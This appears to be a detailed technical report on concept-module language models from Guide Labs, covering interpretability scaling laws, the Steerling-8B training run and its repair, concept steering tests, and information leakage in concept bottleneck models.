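Here e is the limit the measure approaches as compute grows, A sets how far away it starts, and β sets how fast it closes that distance. The sign is plus for the two losses, which approach their limits from above, and minus for contribution and alignment, which approach theirs from below. In the diffusion models, β is 0.349 for alignment, so ten times the compute removes 55 per cent of the remaining distance to the limit. The same increase removes 28 per cent for contribution and 12 per cent for concept loss.

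All four measures improved in both families. Differences in compute accounted for 50% to 73% of the variation between models, as measured by the R² of the fitted curves.

Madsen and colleagues used the curves from the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's scores. The second column below shows each curve's value at the small models' highest compute level, calculated from the published limits and exponents.

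| Measure | Curve at the highest small-model level | Predicted for 8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.82 | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.6 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss | 7.2 | 2.19 | 1.55 |

Contribution and alignment improved, but by less than predicted. Contribution rose by about 0.05, while the curve implied a rise of about 0.10. Assuming no change from the top of the curve would have given an error of 0.05, hardly worse than the curve's 0.04. The alignment forecast was more useful, with an error of 0.10 against about 0.2 for assuming no change.

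For concept loss, the predicted and actual values both round to 0.002, and Madsen and colleagues put the error within 0.0004. The scores of all the small models span only about 0.0008, so an error of 0.0004 would be about half that range.

Independence loss was lower than predicted. Madsen and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models separate known and discovered concepts even better than expected, but the August analysis makes that interpretation harder to believe.

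### August 2026: parameters and tokens

A curve based on compute alone gives the same prediction for very different models. By the study's formula for compute, a transformer with 200 million parameters and a concept module uses 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations on about 46 billion tokens. One with 1.5 billion parameters uses the same amount on about 9 billion tokens. The worry about larger models concerns their capacity, so the difference between these two models matters.

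In the revised report, Madsen and colleagues fitted a second law with separate terms for parameters P and tokens D:

m(P, D) = e ± (A₁ × P^(−α) + A₂ × D^(−β))

R² was between 0.49 and 0.75 with compute alone and between 0.62 and 0.94 with the new law. Some of this rise is automatic, because the new law has five fitted parameters instead of three. But for alignment in the autoregressive models, R² rose from 0.56 to 0.93, which is hard to explain by two extra parameters alone. Models trained with equal compute differ depending on how that compute was used.

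Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameter count. At equal compute, larger models scored better on both, even though they were trained on less text. Alignment improved mainly with the number of training tokens, and in the autoregressive models parameter count made almost no difference. Contribution depended on both parameters and tokens, so no single way of dividing a compute budget is best for all four measures.

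This is the most direct evidence so far against the worry. If extra capacity let a model work around its concept layer, and the measures could detect this, the larger models at each compute level should have had worse concept loss, but they had better concept loss. The evidence is weaker for alignment, because adding parameters without adding text neither improved it much nor visibly harmed it. Guide Labs suggests that parameters give a model the capacity to encode a concept, while data clarify what the concept means.

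A higher exponent in this law means that a term shrinks faster. For concept loss in the autoregressive models, α is 0.093 and β is 0.767, so ten times the parameters removes only 19 per cent of the parameter term, while ten times the tokens removes 83 per cent of the token term. Over the range that Guide Labs tested, the token term had already become small, and most of the remaining differences came from parameters, despite the larger exponent for tokens. With much less text, tokens could matter more.

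For Steerling-8B, the new joint law predicts a contribution of 0.844 (actual 0.876), an alignment of 3.97 (actual 3.77) and an independence loss of 0.62. The actual independence loss is 1.55, two and a half times the prediction, so by this law the model separates its concepts worse than expected. Guide Labs' August post still describes this result as better than predicted. That is true for the curve based on compute alone, but the joint law fits the small diffusion models much better (R² of 0.94 against 0.75).

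### Why "flat" became "improving"

The December and June results don't contradict each other, because they come from different measures and different models.

For detection, Guide Labs replaced AUC with concept loss. AUC depends only on how a model ranks passages, so it can stay the same while concept loss falls. If a model that already ranks every passage correctly lowers the probability it gives to absent concepts from 0.0024 to 0.0018, its concept loss drops by about 0.0006 and its AUC stays at 100 per cent. That drop is most of the difference in concept loss between the best and worst models in the June study. Guide Labs reported an AUC for Steerling-8B in February but has not published AUCs for the June models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the larger ones also rank passages better.

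Whether concept detection appears to change with scale also depends on when in training it is measured. Madsen and colleagues found that concept loss in the diffusion models had almost no relation to compute before the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero. The trend had an R² of 0.014 before that phase and 0.648 after it. The trend in alignment was much more stable, at about 0.45 points for each tenfold increase in compute both before and after.

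Alignment also differs from token control, since a concept can shift from ten random words to ten fitting ones without becoming more concentrated. The August finding fits the December result fairly well. If Ismail and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same amount of text, a measure that depends mainly on that amount should hardly have changed between them.

The architecture also changed. The December models had no separate residual, so by the later definition their concept contribution was 1 at every size. The June models have a residual, and their concept contribution rises towards 1 as compute increases. This is an improvement within the new design, but it doesn't make the June models more dependent on concepts than the December models.

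### How far the evidence reaches

Madsen and colleagues say their study covers "three orders of magnitude of compute", or a factor of 1,000, but the small models with a concept module cover a factor of about 31. The wider range depends on Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the highest level in the small-model study. On a logarithmic scale, which is usual for such curves, the extrapolation from that level to Steerling-8B therefore spans about 1.6 times the range covered by the small models.

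The only model at the large end of this gap is Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, so the curves for the autoregressive family have no large model to confirm them. Steerling-8B was also trained on a different mix of text from the small models, and it had a second training stage that changed the independence loss and taught the model to respond to steering. If it scores well on alignment, that stage, rather than size, may account for some of the result. At the end of October 2026, the most recent post on Guide Labs' blog was about running the models efficiently, and no post since August had announced a new comparison of sizes.

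The fitted function, e ± A × C^(−β), can only rise or only fall as compute grows, so it cannot capture a reversal. If alignment rose over the first three compute levels and dipped slightly at the fourth, the best fit would level off, and the dip would be counted as noise. The joint law has the same limitation for parameters and for tokens. Models that start to bypass their concepts only above some size would produce this kind of late dip, so the fitted curves are no evidence that larger models won't do this. Plotting the average score at each level, or fitting a curve that allows a turning point, would be a better test, although four levels would still be few.

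The fits also disagree about where the measures are heading. These are the estimated limits e:

| Measure | Autoregressive, compute only | Autoregressive, joint law | Diffusion, compute only | Diffusion, joint law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.31 | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Concept contribution | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Concept alignment | 5.00 | 4.64 | 3.92 | 5.00 |

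For the diffusion models, the compute-only curve implies that concepts will eventually account for all of the logit magnitude, while the joint law implies that about 14 per cent will always come from the residual. Steerling-8B is already slightly above the joint law's predicted maximum, though within its margin of error. For alignment, one law predicts that the diffusion models will level off just above their present score, and the other predicts that they will reach the top of the scale. Madsen and colleagues warn that many of these limits are only bounds. The data show that the measures improved over the range they tested, but are not good enough to forecast how interpretable a much larger model would be.

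### Small models with an oversized concept module

The concept library stayed the same while the transformers grew more than 600-fold. The smallest models therefore consist mostly of concept module:

| Transformer parameters | Width d | Module's share of all parameters | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 320 | 89% | 0.056 |
| 87 million | 768 | 55% | 0.036 |
| 401 million | 1,280 | 26% | 0.028 |
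| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 12% | 0.021 |
| 5.7 billion | 3,840 | 5% | 0.016 |
| 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4,096 | 4% | 0.016 |

In the smallest model, a six-layer transformer has to produce hidden states from which the module can recognise 33,732 concepts. The module uses about two thirds of the model's computation per token, which leaves little for processing the text. Such a model would probably detect concepts poorly. If a larger model does better, this may only show that it processes text better than a very small model with a large concept module attached.

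Madsen and colleagues recognise this problem for language-modelling loss. They say the fixed library makes the smallest models worse than they should be, which makes the improvement with compute look too steep. They don't apply this reasoning to the four interpretability measures, where it seems just as relevant.

The worry about larger models applies to the bottom rows of the table, where the transformer has plenty of capacity and the module is small by comparison. Most of the study's range is in the rows above. An easy check would be to leave out every model whose module takes up more than, say, a fifth of its parameters and fit the curves again. Another check, which would take more compute, would be to train small models with smaller libraries so that the module's share stays constant. If the measures still improved with size, an oversized module could not be the reason.

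Madsen and colleagues also used the same peak learning rate for every size, although the best rate usually depends on size. This could make some sizes look worse than they are, but it's hard to say which ones.

### More room in wider models

Guide Labs attributes the improvement to larger models' wider hidden states, which have more room to keep concepts apart.

The overlap between two random directions in a space of d dimensions is the sum of the products of their entries, with both vectors scaled to length 1. It is zero on average, but its typical size is 1/√d, which is 0.056 at width 320 and 0.016 at width 4,096.

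Careful arrangement can't improve on this very much. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound. If N directions share d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least

√((N − d) / (d × (N − 1)))

The overlap among the 134,928 known and discovered concepts is 0.056 at width 320 and 0.015 at width 4,096, almost the same as for random directions. Liu and colleagues also show that the harm to a model comes from the squared overlap, which is proportional to 1/width and so is about 13 times smaller in the wider model.

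This can make a large difference to detection. Suppose a hidden state contains 30 active concepts in random directions, each with strength 1. When the module checks for an absent concept, it should ideally read 0, but overlaps with the 30 active concepts typically add up to an error of √(30/d), where d is the model's width. That is 0.31 at width 320 and 0.09 at width 4,096. With a threshold of 0.5, the narrow model would wrongly report about 5 per cent of absent concepts (some 1,700), and the wide model almost none. A trained model can have less overlap than random directions would produce, especially between concepts that often occur together, so the real difference should be smaller.

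The argument depends on the number of active concepts staying the same. If the wide model had 384 active concepts instead of 30, its error would also be 0.31 and its advantage would be gone. Guide Labs fixed both the size of the library and the number of concepts that the finished module may use per token. Nothing fixes these numbers in an ordinary language model, which may use its extra width to represent more concepts. The usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret assumes that they do represent more concepts, so the result with a fixed library doesn't refute it. The result shows that a given set of concepts can become easier to detect when the model gets wider.

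The explanation also doesn't apply to all the concepts. The embeddings of the discovered concepts lie in a 256-dimensional subspace at every model size, so they don't gain room from each other as the model grows. The known concepts do gain room outside that subspace, which can take up four fifths of the dimensions at width 320 but only a sixteenth at width 4,096. In one respect this makes Guide Labs' results more impressive, because concept contribution rose even though the discovered concepts can cover less of the hidden state in wider models, which should push more of the prediction into the residual.

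For independence loss, the geometric explanation is much weaker than it looks. Take a single known concept with embedding K and activation k, and a single discovered one with embedding U and activation u. Adding up the squared covariances between all entries of the two parts gives

|K|² × |U|² × cov(k, u)²

where |K| and |U| are the lengths of the embeddings. The angle between K and U does not appear. Two concepts at right angles get a bad score if they tend to switch on together, and two with identical embeddings get a perfect score if they don't. More room for separate directions can therefore lower this loss only indirectly, by making it easier for the module to tell the concepts apart when it reads the hidden state.

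Most of the apparent improvement with parameters could come from how the later version of the measure is normalized. It divides the sum above by d², so it falls with width if the two parts keep the same length. In the June models, the number of parameters P grows roughly as d^2.6, so dividing by d² would make the loss fall as P^(−0.77). For comparison, Madsen and colleagues fitted parameter exponents of 0.90 for the diffusion models and 1.09 for the autoregressive ones.

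The December result from Ismail and colleagues is better evidence on this point. Their formula sums the squared covariances without dividing by d², so width alone can't explain why independence still improved with size. It could have improved because the two parts became shorter.

Adding layers without widening the hidden state would be a good test of the geometric explanation. If detection improved just as much, the extra room in a wider hidden state could not be the cause. The June study has no two models that differ only in depth, though some differ in width but not depth, such as the two with 17 layers and widths of 1,280 and 1,792.

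### The cost in capability

So far, adding a concept module seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly, if at all. In the December study, models with and without the module had almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training, especially at the larger sizes. This matters because keeping concepts readable would be of little use if the module made large models much worse at predicting text.

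In the June study, the fitted loss of the autoregressive models falls with compute as C^(−0.060) without the module and C^(−0.070) with it. For the diffusion models, the exponents are −0.053 and −0.072. The 90 per cent intervals don't overlap in either case, so the curves move closer together as compute grows, although Guide Labs describes them as parallel with a small constant gap. This narrowing favours the module, but at least part of it probably comes from the oversized library in the small models.

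A curve fitted to the small diffusion models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 10 per cent lower than predicted. This difference is the forecast's error, not the amount by which the concept module raises the loss. To measure that amount at this size, Guide Labs would have to train the same model on the same data without the module, and the largest such runs in the June study used only 10²⁰ operations.

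Comparisons with other companies' models are a poor way to measure the effect of Steerling-8B's concept module. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, against an average of 57.8 for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in training data and methods, so the six-point gap could be larger or smaller than the module's effect.

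## What happened during the training of an 8-billion-parameter model

The curves in the previous section compare finished models. Madsen and colleagues also published a record of Steerling-8B's training run, which is less smooth than those curves. Independence loss got much worse in the final third of the main run, and the resulting model responded poorly to steering. Guide Labs then tried to repair both problems in the second stage of training and partly succeeded.

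### The main run

Guide Labs trained the model on 320 A100 graphics processors for about 21 days. Every 50 billion tokens it saved a copy of the model and measured five capability benchmarks and the four interpretability measures. Over 1.2 trillion tokens, the interpretability measures went as follows:

| Measure | Course of the run | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Fell early, then crept up | 0.002 |
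| Independence loss (lower is better) | Stayed near zero for two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 | 1.907 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Dipped slightly, then climbed from 0.62 | 0.851 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | Rose to nearly 4 in the first third, then settled back | 3.73 |

Only concept contribution ended the run near its best value. Alignment peaked within the first 400 billion tokens, and the next 800 billion did not raise it further, which is odd given the August finding that alignment improves mainly with training data. Several training settings changed during the run, so it is not a clean test of the effect of data. Still, a law fitted to finished models evidently doesn't describe how a single model develops during training.

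The model's scores on two capability benchmarks also declined. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, peaked around the midpoint of training, then fell by about a quarter to 29.8 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, followed a similar pattern. The model's loss on held-out text gave little warning because it levelled off and stayed there. Guide Labs saw some of these signs during the run, but expected the scores to recover and continued training to the planned 1.2 trillion tokens.

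### The diagnosis

Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to two settings that changed during the run. One was the share of tokens masked, which Guide Labs increased as training went on. The centre of the masking range moved from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, so a typical 150-token chunk went from about 120 visible tokens to about 30.

The other setting is teacher forcing. Guide Labs gave the output head the true labels less and less often, so the head relied more on the module's predictions. Madsen and colleagues argue that with less context and less supervision, the known and discovered concepts ended up carrying overlapping information, which they call late-training entanglement.

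To test whether masking explained the drop in MMLU, the researchers trained the model from the end of the main run on another 10 billion tokens in two ways. Its MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 41.6 per cent when all levels of masking were equally likely, but fell to 28.0 per cent when masking was centred on 80 per cent.

They published no such experiment for independence loss. The only evidence there is that the loss rose at loosely the same time as the settings changed. When it began to climb, two thirds of the way through the run, the centre of the masking range was at about 60 per cent and rising steadily. Teacher forcing for the known concepts had reached its lowest level at the halfway point. For the discovered concepts, it was at roughly 70 per cent and falling slowly. None of these settings changed abruptly when the loss began to rise, so the diagnosis is right only if gradual changes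 have a sudden effect beyond some threshold. That is possible, but anything else that builds up over a long run would fit the curve about as well.

Overlap may not explain the entire rise in independence loss. The loss also grows with the size of the known and discovered parts, whose contribution was increasing. At a concept contribution of 0.62, their combined logit magnitude is 1.6 times that of the residual, and at 0.85 it is 5.7 times. Some of this change could come from a shrinking residual, but if the two parts also grew, independence loss would have risen even without more overlap.

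### What the small-scale tests missed

Before the main run, Guide Labs chose its settings with ablations, which are small training runs that change one setting at a time. The runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 30 billion tokens of training data. Madsen and colleagues write that the entanglement "was not visible" at this scale.

Their published ablation results could not have revealed it because they cover loss on held-out text, two capability benchmarks, concept contribution and concept alignment, but not independence loss. The scaling study did measure independence loss, but its diffusion models trained with all levels of masking equally likely, not on the schedule that Guide Labs blames.

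A small run that tracked the right measure might still have missed the problem. The masking schedule follows the fraction of the run completed, so the ablation models went through the same range of masking as Steerling-8B in far fewer tokens. The final third was 10 billion tokens in a small run and 400 billion in the main run. If the overlap builds up slowly under heavy masking, a small run ends before it becomes noticeable.

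The ablation model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and Steerling-8B on 150. Small-scale tests usually shrink the model and the training data together, and the problem may not have appeared in this one because training was shorter, rather than because the model had fewer parameters. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 225 billion tokens would match Steerling-8B's ratio and, by the 6PD rule, take about 3.5 per cent of the main run's compute. If independence loss rose in that run too, the problem would lie in the long schedule, and if it didn't, model size would become a more likely cause.

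### The steering test

An alignment score of 3.73 out of 5 means that the words a concept makes more likely usually fit its name. Madsen and colleagues tested whether strengthening a concept produces text about it, using 72 randomly chosen concepts on a late checkpoint from the main run.

To steer towards a concept, the software adds its embedding to the hidden state at every position still to be filled in, from a chosen layer of the transformer onwards. The model then continues a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. A language-model judge gives each continuation two scores from 0 to 2. The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is weak or indirect, and 2 if it is clearly present. The quality score measures fluency and coherence. Madsen and colleagues combined the averages of the two scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

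combined score = 2 ÷ (1/concept + 1/quality)

For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. Madsen and colleagues describe the loss of quality as substantial, though steered text scored only 0.14 points lower than unsteered text. Most of the quality gap between steering and prompting arose because prompting improved the text above that unsteered baseline.

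A combined score of about 1 can overstate how well steering worked, because it is calculated from the average concept and quality scores across all texts. Suppose one continuation is entirely about desserts but unreadable (concept 2, quality 0), and another is fluent but never mentions them (concept 0, quality 2). Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1, although neither text is useful. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, which avoids this problem. By that measure, steering scored 0.843.

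For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, activation stayed near zero no matter how strongly the software added the concept's embedding.

### Why good token scores did not give control

Concept alignment and token control both test the last step of the computation, from a concept's embedding to the words it makes more likely. Steering adds the embedding earlier, inside the transformer. The concept then switches on only if the added vector's effect persists through the remaining layers and the module detects the concept in the result.

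Nothing in the main run trained the module to do this. It uses one set of numbers to detect a concept and a separate set, the embedding, to express it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the Dessert unit switches on when the second is high, and the Dessert embedding is (2, 0). The embedding may correctly favour "cream" and "cake", but adding it changes only the first number, so the unit stays off however large the addition. In a real model, later layers mix the numbers, which may or may not help. Madsen and colleagues explain the failures similarly, saying that the model had no way of responding to an injected concept because its training had never included one.

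Steering can change the text even when the unit stays off, because the added vector remains part of the hidden state and can reach the output head through the residual. A steered passage about desserts is therefore not proof that the Dessert unit produced it.

Token scores also concern one word at a time, so a concept can have excellent token control and still make the text unreadable. Steering pushes in the same direction at every open position, but a passage needs variety. If the push gave "cake" a probability of 30 per cent at every position, and nothing in the context counteracted it, a 128-token continuation would contain "cake" about 38 times.

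### The repair

Guide Labs used the second stage of training, on 150 billion tokens, to address these problems and the weak benchmark scores. It returned to masking all levels equally often and lowered the learning rate to zero. It also phased out teacher forcing, so that by the end the module used only its own activations.

Three changes concerned the structure of the concept module's output. Guide Labs limited each token to its strongest concepts, deleted the residual more often during training, and split the independence loss into two parts of equal weight:

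L(independence) = ½ L(û, k̂) + ½ L(ε, k̂)

The first part keeps the discovered concepts û separate from the known ones k̂, as before. The second does the same for the residual ε. It was needed because, without teacher forcing, the old loss no longer constrained what the transformer left in the residual, so the residual could have contained a copy of Dessert.

Guide Labs built a dataset of about 400 million tokens to teach the model to respond to steering, with labels for individual words instead of whole chunks. The model trained on this dataset four times near the start of the second stage. During these passes, the software injected a concept at masked positions where the concept belonged, and training added two losses to the usual language-modelling loss.

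The "respond" loss is the negative logarithm of the concept's activation k, averaged over those positions. It is 4.6 when the activation is 0.01 and 0.1 when the activation is 0.9. The loss therefore targets the silent third directly, by pushing the unit to switch on when the software injects its embedding.

The "express" loss concerns the words. For each concept, Guide Labs listed its most characteristic tokens, those with the highest lift. The loss is

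L(express) = −ln (sum of exp(logit) over the listed tokens ÷ the same sum over all tokens)

again averaged over the injected positions. If dessert words have a combined probability of 2 per cent, the loss is 3.9, and at 50 per cent it is 0.7.

The fraction inside the logarithm of the express loss is almost the formula for token control. However, token control counts the ten tokens the concept favours most, while the express loss uses a list of fitting words fixed in advance. Token control is also computed from the embedding alone, while the express loss uses the model's full prediction in context. Training on this loss directly rewards a concept for concentrating probability on its typical words. If someone measured token control in the finished Steerling-8B and found it high, that would be weak evidence that concentration persists as models grow without such training.

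### How much the repair helped

Madsen and colleagues measured the model before and after the second stage. In August, they added results for a version that Guide Labs had then trained to follow instructions:

| Measure | After the main run | After the second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
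| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Steering (combined score) | 1.020 | 1.148 | not reported |

Independence loss fell by 19 per cent in the second stage. This drop is hard to attribute to the two-part loss because so much else changed at the same time. Independence loss fell much more in the small diffusion models after similar changes at the end of training, without a two-part loss. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it also remained far above its near-zero level during most of the main run.

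Alignment rose by only 0.04 points, although the express loss trains a similar quantity. The steering phases covered about 1.6 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of the second stage, and the model can lower the express loss by changing its transformer while leaving the embeddings mostly unchanged.

Steering improved more clearly. To find out whether the steering phases were responsible, Madsen and colleagues ran a shorter second stage of 10 billion tokens with and without them:

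| Model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short second stage, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short second stage with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full second stage with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

About 40 per cent of the improvement in the short run came without any steering training, and so, surprisingly, did most of the gain in the concept score. The steering phases raised that score by only 0.036 and mainly improved the quality of the text, although both of their special losses target the concept. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that the model responded poorly because it had never been exposed to an injected concept. However, the results cover 72 concepts and have no published margins of error, so small differences such as the 0.036 gain may be noise.

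The full second stage scored lower than the short one, possibly because the steering phases came at the beginning and their effect faded during the long ordinary training that followed. The two runs also used different mixtures of text, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Running the steering test at several points in the second stage would show whether the effect faded.

After the repair, steering scored 1.148, still just below prompting's pre-repair score of 1.156. Madsen and colleagues did not report a new score for prompting, which may also have improved because the model had become much more capable. They found that a single injection was enough to activate the target concept after the steering phases, but they did not report a new count of the concepts that stay inactive.

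### Instruction training and the diagnosis

Results from the last stage, instruction training, complicate the account of what went wrong in the main run. Guide Labs trained the model on dialogues, keeping the interpretability losses but dropping the two steering losses. Contribution and alignment rose slightly, while independence loss rose to 2.863, above its peak in the main run.

Madsen and colleagues say the cause of this second rise is unclear. Heavy masking can't explain it, because all levels of masking were equally likely in this stage. Nor can the move away from true labels, because Guide Labs had already stopped using them in the second stage, when independence loss fell. The researchers suggest that concepts may work differently in dialogue, where an answer can involve quite different concepts from the question before it, while neighbouring chunks of ordinary text tend to share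 concepts.

The two rises may have separate causes, but together they suggest that a model can easily lose independence when its training method or text changes, even if its size stays the same.

### Later tests of steering

The model that Guide Labs released in February 2026 had already been through the second stage. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested it on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997.

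The 72-concept test gave the repaired model a concept score of 1.247 and a quality score of 1.064. The scores probably differ because of the prompts, the concepts and the strength of the push, since a stronger push usually brings out more of the concept but makes the text less fluent. A single score describes only one point on this trade-off, so a fair comparison of models would need quality plotted against concept score at many strengths. Nguyen's average of 0.783 is below the level that the June report's judge would call weak or indirect, and the post doesn't include a comparison with prompting.

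A month later, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied steering to harmful requests, such as questions about making explosives. It combined suppressing the concepts active in a harmful answer with replacing the model's concept activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 80 to 29 per cent. Guide Labs reports that this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a different one, LLaMA-8B, which may account for part of the difference.

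This is good evidence that concept activations affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence for control through individual named concepts, because copying the whole pattern of a refusal works even if the individual concepts are mislabeled. The method would also make the model refuse harmless requests if applied to them, and the post gives no figure for those.

For the instruction-trained version there are only examples. In *Introducing Clarity*, which presented Guide Labs' chat service, Plant and Guo (2026) amplified the concept "Marine Sea Life" to turn an answer about African animals towards fish. They also suppressed "Person-Role Nouns" to make a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral. That name does not refer to gender, so a user would probably have to find out by trial and error which concept to suppress.

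All these tests used Steerling-8B or versions of it. Guide Labs' August study of model size did not test steering, so there is no evidence on whether control over generated text gets better or worse as models with a concept module grow. The alignment curve can't fill this gap, because Steerling-8B scored 3.73 on alignment at the end of the main run, higher than most of the small models, yet about a third of the concepts in the steering test did not switch on.

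## How predictions can get around the named concepts

A network with a concept module can match the concept labels without relying on those concepts for its predictions. It can instead carry the information it needs in small variations of the known activations, in the discovered concepts or in the residual. Most research on this problem concerns the known activations in image classifiers, which are small enough to train many times under different conditions.

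### Leakage

A concept unit leaks if its activation carries more information about the output, or about other concepts, than its true label does. In the June version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Suppose half of all passages are about sport, and the next word is equally likely to be "she" or "he" whether or not the passage is about sport. Knowing the true label then doesn't help predict the pronoun. But if the unit's activation is 0.9 for women's sport, 0.7 for men's sport and 0 for everything else, the activation is enough to predict the pronoun in every sports passage. The unit's AUC is still 100 per cent, because its activation is higher for every sports passage than for any non-sports passage.

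A linear output head can use this difference. Suppose a full activation of Sports would add 10 to the logit of "she" relative to "he", and the rest of the hidden state subtracts 8. Sports then adds 9 in a passage about women, for a total of +1, and 7 in a passage about men, for a total of −1. The probability of "she" is 73 per cent in the first passage and 27 per cent in the second. A list of contributions would show Sports as a large influence on the pronoun in both. Switching Sports off to steer the model away from sport would leave the −8 in place, so the model would write "he" nearly every time.

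Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) traces the idea to two 2021 papers. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that a network responds to, and showed that an accurate concept predictor may rely on parts unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded activations let the output head use information about other concepts or the task.

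The formal definition uses mutual information. I(a; b) is the average number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and H(b) is the uncertainty at the start. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what an activation ĉ and its true label c reveal about the output y:

task leakage = I(ĉ; y) ÷ H(y) − I(c; y) ÷ H(y)

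Negative leakage values count as zero, since they mean the model has learned the concept badly. In the sports example, the pronoun has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The label removes none of it, and the activation removes all of it in half the passages, so the leakage is 0.5. A similar formula for interconcept leakage measures how much more two activations reveal about each other than their labels do.

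### What training asks of a concept unit

Almost nothing in ordinary training discourages a concept unit from carrying extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss rewards a unit for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. In the worst case, they write, a unit could encode the entire input and still meet the objective. If the extra information helps the output head, the task loss rewards the unit for carrying it.

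Their remedy is another loss, which penalizes the gap between the unit's value and the value predicted from the label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the unit towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Any variation among passages with the same label then increases the loss, and leaked information has to be in that variation.

The argument is weaker for a unit that outputs a single number between 0 and 1, as in Guide Labs' concept module. If every activation had its own label and the concept loss reached zero, each activation would equal its label and could carry no other information. But Guide Labs' labels describe whole chunks. Once one token in a sports chunk has a Sports activation of 0.99, the concept loss for Sports is at most 0.01, whatever the activations of the other 149 tokens are. Some variation among those activations is legitimate, because not every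 word in a sports passage is about sport, but the concept loss can't be used to tell this variation from leakage.

### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on three artificial datasets and two real ones, one of photographs of 200 bird species and the other of images of skin lesions. To test whether a model relied only on its named concepts, they replaced all its concept activations with the true concept labels. A head that relies only on the concepts should then do as well as one trained on the true labels, while a head that relies on leaked information does worse because the replacement removes that information.

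They also picked pairs of models that ordinary scores cannot tell apart. The concept weight in this table is the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss, and the last column is the shortfall in accuracy against a head trained on true labels:

| Dataset | Concept units and weight | Concept AUC | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probabilities, 5 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
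| Table of numbers | Logits, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Logits, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | Logits, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both models in the last pair detect every concept perfectly and classify every image correctly. When they are given the true concepts, one still classifies every image correctly and the other gets two thirds of them wrong. Steerling-8B's AUC of 96.2 per cent is therefore little evidence of how much it leaks. The task leakage score is a better measure, and its correlation with the accuracy lost was between 0.49 and 0.84 on the eight dataset versions tested.

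Leakage fell as the concept loss got more weight, but it levelled off above zero. At weights above about 10, the models often failed to learn the task. More expressive units leaked more. Logits, which can take any value, leaked more than probabilities, and putting extra weight on the concept loss reduced their leakage less. Some models use still more expressive units, representing each concept by a vector computed separately for each input. One such model kept about the same accuracy on the bird photographs after its designers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts, so most of the information needed to recognise a species can't have come from the named concepts.

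Two other causes of leakage matter more for language models. One is an incomplete set of concepts. Parisini and colleagues removed enough concepts that the accuracy of even a head trained on the true labels fell from near-perfect to between 66 and 84 per cent, and leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The other is an output head too simple for the task. When the right answer was a non-linear function of the concepts and the head was linear, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, and giving the concept loss more weight generally could not make up for the linear head.

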